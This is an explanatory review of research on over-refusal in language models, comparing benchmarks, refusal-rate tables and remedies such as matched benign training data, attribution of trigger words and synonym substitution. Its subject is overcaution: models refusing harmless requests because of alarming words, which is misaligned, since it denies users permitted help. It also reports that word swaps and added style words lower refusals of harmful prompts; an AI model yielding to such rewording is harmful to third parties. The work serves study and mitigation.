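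In a 2023 test by Röttger and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of safe questions, such as where to buy a can of coke, and partly refused another 21.6%. The researchers blamed "lexical overfitting", meaning the model was too sensitive to particular words. But the words were only part of the cause, because deleting the standing instructions that Meta placed before every conversation cut full refusals to 14% without any retraining.

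OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 automatically generated prompts. Researchers often use its hard subset of 1,319 harmless prompts. It also includes 655 toxic prompts to detect models that answer everything.

In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for harmless prompts that models refuse. GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote a starting prompt to add sensitive words, a misleading context or strong emotion, and combined the most promising versions. The search favoured prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused with confidence, and GPT-4o discarded any that it judged unsafe. Nine models refused the resulting 582 prompts 35% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the next-best test. Human annotators considered about 93% of the prompts safe, so a few of the refusals may have been right.

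In August 2026, Jordan ran these tests and several others on six commercial models (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). The table shows the percentage of prompts for which two judge models agreed that the reply was a refusal. FalseReject is another recent set of harmless prompts, and HarmBench contains harmful ones.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
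|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 6.2 | 32.8 | 9.9 | 25.9 | 19.3 | 7.0 |
| FalseReject | 15.7 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 15.2 |
| EvoRefuse | 2.2 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 59.7 | 98.4 | 71.2 | 94.2 | 91.6 | 82.2 |

These models now score about the same on XSTest, and they refuse far fewer EvoRefuse prompts than the older models that Wu and colleagues tested. They still refuse many prompts from OR-Bench and FalseReject.

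The table counts only refusals that the model wrote. A separate classifier stopped another 17.4% of the harmless prompts (OR-Bench's hard set) and 34.6% of the harmful ones (HarmBench) before Opus 5 could finish a reply. Counting these, Opus 5 turned down 23.6% of the harmless prompts and 94.3% of the harmful ones, which puts it close to GPT-5 mini. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The written refusals support this, but a user whose request the classifier blocks also gets no answer. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers still block some benign uses, though fewer than when Fable 5 came out.

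Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Over all of Jordan's prompts, a search for stock refusal openings gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the search undercounted refusals, giving a rate of 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases, so their figures could be too high or too low.

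General tests also provide little information about specialist work. BioTIER covers harmless biology, and *RefusalBench* (2026) has 141 prompts on biological research. It also has 15 more that a model should refuse, because a model that answers everything would also have a low refusal rate.

### Matched benign examples

Developers usually try to limit over-refusal by mixing ordinary instructions into refusal training. Xue and colleagues argue that such data is too unlike the harmful requests to help much. They instead paired the stripped requests with helpful answers, and compared the resulting 248 benign examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a public instruction collection. The table shows percentages for the uncensored Llama 3.

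| Measure | Before training | Alpaca | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School maths problems refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The matched examples prevented much of the over-refusal but made the model less safe. On SORRY-Bench, it answered nearly six times as many harmful requests as it did after training with Alpaca. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the model answered 25.3% of harmful requests with the matched examples, compared with 8.2% with Alpaca.

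The paper states that its method brought refusals below their level before training, but its results for this kind of training don't show that on any test, for either Llama or the Qwen model. With other training methods, refusals did fall below the starting level in two cases. In one, they fell from 56% to 39% on a set of harmless requests to Llama 2.

The best evidence for matching comes from a further test that used benign data built from the level 2 and level 3 rewrites. The model then refused 54.6% and 60.3% of the everyday requests, respectively, about as many as with Alpaca, so the benign data's closeness to the harmful requests mattered a lot.

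A model that refuses 96% of maths problems has probably learned to refuse almost by default, and the matched data may help partly by preventing this. Xue and colleagues suggest that matching helps most in technical subjects because words such as "inject" and "drop" are alarming in one setting and routine in another. Their explanation fits database queries but hardly fits school maths.

### Stock refusal sentences

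The response matters as well as the request. Many training refusals open with a stock sentence, such as an apology, and then give a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones, varying only the form of the refusals. The table shows the percentage of requests the model answered.

| Response to harmful requests in training | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) |
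|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39 | 2 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reason | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| Reason only | 71 | 2 | 6 |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80 | 4 | 5 |

Opening a refusal cheerfully did nearly as much damage as opening it with an apology. A model can probably learn any fixed opening easily as a reaction to a few alarming words, whereas a reason has to fit the request. Naming the act, for example by stating that counterfeiting is illegal, helped further.

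Dropping the stock sentence made the model slightly less safe on direct requests. It made little difference on four tests with disguised harmful requests, where the model answered 20% of them without the sentence and 21% with it.

Kim and Kim also tested directly whether training can attach refusal to a chosen word. They picked five words and trained five models on the same requests. For each model, they used the stock refusal only in responses to requests containing one particular word, and responded to all other requests with a reason alone. They then asked the models 50 harmless questions about each word.

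| Word | Answered, no stock refusals | Answered, stock refusal tied to this word | Answered, stock refusal tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

In every row, the model that had refusal paired with that word answered the fewest questions. The gap is only a few questions for "kill" and "money", and most of the drop for "money" occurred no matter which word was paired with refusal. For "shoot", the gap is at least eight questions out of 50. Only the responses differed between models, so this is good evidence that the pairing created the sensitivity.

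### Scoring the words of a prompt

Nobody knows in advance which words will make a trained model refuse. Prompt attribution scores each word in a prompt by how much it contributed to the reply. It keeps the model fixed and varies only the prompt, unlike methods that trace a behaviour back to training data.

Feature ablation, the simplest method, hides one word and measures how much the probability of refusal falls. Suppose a prompt asks how to kill a process, and only the words "kill" and "process" affect that probability. The probabilities below are invented.

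| Words the model can see | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| "process" | 0.02 |
| "kill" | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.40 |

Hiding "kill" lowers the probability of refusal from 0.40 to 0.02, so "kill" scores 0.38. Hiding "process" raises the probability to 0.70, so "process" scores −0.30, meaning it made refusal less likely.

SHAP averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. "Kill" adds 0.68 if it comes first and 0.38 if it comes second, for an average of 0.53. "Process" adds 0 if it comes first and −0.30 if it comes second, for an average of −0.15. The two scores sum to 0.38, the full difference between including both words and including neither. A long prompt has too many orders to try, so in practice SHAP approximates the average.

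SHAP's averaging helps when a prompt has two alarming words and either alone would cause a refusal. Hiding only one still leaves a refusal, so ablation scores both words zero, while SHAP splits the credit between them.

Integrated gradients works on the numbers that represent each word inside the model:

score of x = (x − x₀) × average of ∂F/∂x along the path from x₀ to x

Here F is the model's tendency to refuse, x is one of those numbers, and x₀ is that number's value in a neutral input. The method gradually changes the whole prompt from the neutral input to the real one and averages how strongly each number affects F along the way. A word's score is the sum of its numbers' scores.

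In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared the three methods on XSB, a set of 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts in which they had marked the words likely to cause a refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, SHAP identified the marked words with an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for integrated gradients and 0.71 for feature ablation.

These figures measure agreement with what people expected to cause refusals. If a model refused because of the phrase "can you help me", an annotator would probably not have marked it, and a method that found it would score lower. Yuan and colleagues don't compare the methods with a plain list of alarming words, which might have matched the annotations about as well.

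Attribution can still show how training changes what a model reacts to. Kim and Kim inspected attribution scores for 79 harmless XSTest questions. In the model trained with stock refusals, the most influential words were risky-sounding in 61% of the questions and uninformative in another 30%. In the model trained on reasons alone, the most influential words carried the question's meaning in 78 of the 79.

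### Words that many models react to

In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used attribution to generate test prompts for 25 models. For each model, they trained a small classifier to predict which requests the model would refuse. They ran integrated gradients on the classifier to score the tokens in a refused prompt, then had GPT-4o-mini write a harmless prompt around the three highest-scoring tokens. This produced 450,000 prompts, of which 30,000 drew refusals from at least five models.

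Models from the same family tended to react to the same tokens. The Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to "sneak" and to "ians", a fragment that ends many names for groups of people. Words related to theft or insults ranked highly in several families. Refusals increased with model size in the Gemma and Qwen families but decreased in the Llama family.

The method misses the polite, everyday phrases that refusal training can turn into triggers, because it divides each token's score by how common the token is in English. If "help" scores 0.30 and "sneak" scores 0.03, but "help" is 100 times as common, "sneak" ends up with ten times the score of "help". The division is useful for keeping words like "the" off the list. The scores also describe the classifiers, which may rely on different words from the models they imitate.

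Wu and colleagues checked some of their attributions by changing the prompt. In a request for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, the gradients attributed the refusal to those two words. Llama-3.1-8B complied when the researchers replaced them with "bold" and "burst". This test gives better evidence of cause than an attribution score, but it rests on a few hand-picked examples, and some of the swaps changed the meaning, as when "overpower someone" with spiciness became "impress someone".

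### Changing one word at a time

In November 2026, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita tested such changes systematically on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most two points.

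They also added alarming words that had nothing to do with the request. On 130 prompts that all eight models had answered, adding one such word at the end raised refusals by 10 to 49 points. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-4B, they counted only cases where the model could pick out the stray word when asked in a fresh chat. Refusals still rose by 19 to 33 points, depending on the word's position.

To find out what these words have in common, Zhang and colleagues added 24 harmful words to 96 prompts, with a neutral word of similar length as a control for each ("garden" for "bomb"). They compared the hidden states just before the model starts its reply. The differences pointed in much the same direction for most of the words. Adding 1.5 times the average difference to the hidden states of unchanged prompts raised refusals by 4 to 39 points. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect,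 so this direction helps to cause refusals.

They then measured how far each of 71,583 words moved Qwen3.5-4B's hidden state along this direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes moved it furthest towards refusal. Words for a writing style, such as "whimsical", moved it furthest the other way. Adding one of these style words to a harmless prompt that the model tended to refuse cut refusals by 30 points on average. Words such as "educational" did not have this effect, although the researchers had expected them to.

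The ranking predicted behaviour on new prompts well. For 40 words from across the list, its rank correlation with the change in refusals was 0.92. Each of the other seven models had its own ranking, and the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.96. The rankings differed a good deal between models, though 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight.

The ranking was less useful for choosing a replacement. Replacing the worst word with a random harmless synonym lowered refusals by 4 to 24 points, and using the synonym with the best score instead lowered them by only 2 to 8 points more.

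### Does refusal follow keywords?

Single words clearly affect refusals, but a pure keyword rule fits the evidence badly. XSTest's safe and unsafe questions share many alarming words. A model that relied on those words alone would treat both sets alike, yet in 2023 GPT-4 fully answered 92% of the safe questions and refused all but one of the unsafe ones. Newer models may do well on XSTest partly because they have trained on it, a risk Pu and colleagues see in all fixed public tests, but GPT-4 was released before XSTest.

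*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) separates the two influences more directly, using 120 prompts for each combination of harmful or harmless requests with or without alarming words. In a logistic regression, real harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 (coefficient 5.12) and alarming words by about 9 (coefficient 2.20). The comparison may understate the role of words, because the word list covered only eight kinds of harm and left out phrases such as "insider trading", which a model could easily have learned to react to as well.

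Single words may also trigger refusals partly by changing what the request seems to mean. When Zhang and colleagues added highly ranked words to harmless prompts, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted in 98.6% of the refusals. It had misread the request rather than reacted to the word regardless of meaning. The synonym test avoids this problem better, although language models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning.

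Studies of the network's inner workings have reached different conclusions about how a word leads to a refusal. Wu and colleagues found that sensitive words had the most influence in the first 15 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B's attention to a harmful word was no stronger than its attention to the neutral counterpart, and that late layers produced most of the shift towards refusal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, studied the harmless noun, such as "process" after "kill". Models' attention to this noun was weaker in harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Strengthening it did little to prevent refusal, which suggests that the weaker attention is not the main cause.

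These measurements on finished models don't show where the sensitivity came from, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge of their own study. But Kim and Kim's five-word experiment shows that refusal training can produce it, at least in an eight-billion-parameter model.

### What mitigation does to harmful requests

If the same words lead a model to recognise danger and to refuse harmless requests, making it less sensitive to them should reduce both. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they replaced the most alarming word in harmful prompts. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 points across the eight models, although the measured harmfulness of the replies rose by at most four points. The trade-off also appears in commercial models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests related to cyberattacks much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more harmless ones.

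The table compares several remedies. The three studies used different tests and counted refusals differently, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study and model | Treatment | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | None | 11% | 47% |
| | Safety training alone | 47% | 19% |
| | Safety training with harmless look-alikes | 6% | 26% |
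| | The same, with preference training | 2% | 34% |
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama-2-13B | None | 13.2% | 28.5% |
| | Instruction to ignore the trigger word | 7.9% | 30.5% |
| | Rephrased prompt | 2.5% | 32.0% |
| | Less attention to the trigger word | 3.6% | 44.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary safety training | 66% | 5% |
| | Selected parts of the network weakened | 13% | 8% |

Wu and colleagues made the look-alikes with the same search that produced their test, and had GPT-4o answer them. Preference training also includes a refusal to each look-alike and trains the model to prefer the answer. Like Xue and colleagues, they found that benign examples close to the boundary work well. The model still refused more harmful requests than it had before any safety training. The harmless requests in these rows come from XSTest, which Wu and colleagues had studied when designing the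 search, so the gains might be smaller on unfamiliar prompts.

Yuan and colleagues used SHAP to find the trigger words and did not retrain the model. Reducing attention to those words made Llama-2-13B answer far more unsafe prompts, while rephrasing the prompt removed more of the over-refusal and weakened safety much less. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, rephrasing cut refusals of safe prompts from 8.4% to 1.3% and raised the share of unsafe prompts answered only from 68.5% to 70.0%. That small increase is limited reassurance, because the model already answered more than two thirds of the unsafe prompts without rephrasing.

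Wang and colleagues weaken a few attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, but only when the first token of a reply suggests a refusal. Most requests therefore pass through unchanged. The method worked best on the hard OR-Bench prompts in the table. The loss of safety was similarly small on Llama-3-8B, which refused 90% of unsafe requests, down from 93%.

Token Inoculation also made refusals more selective than plain refusal training did, but it relies on the model knowing the hazardous subject. The remedies in this section work mainly on wording, and their tests consist largely of everyday requests with one or two alarming words. A virology student's question may contain only specialist terms that also appear in dangerous requests, and those terms often have no harmless synonym. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with a quarter of their harmful prompts,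 where the word that named the harm had no harmless synonym.
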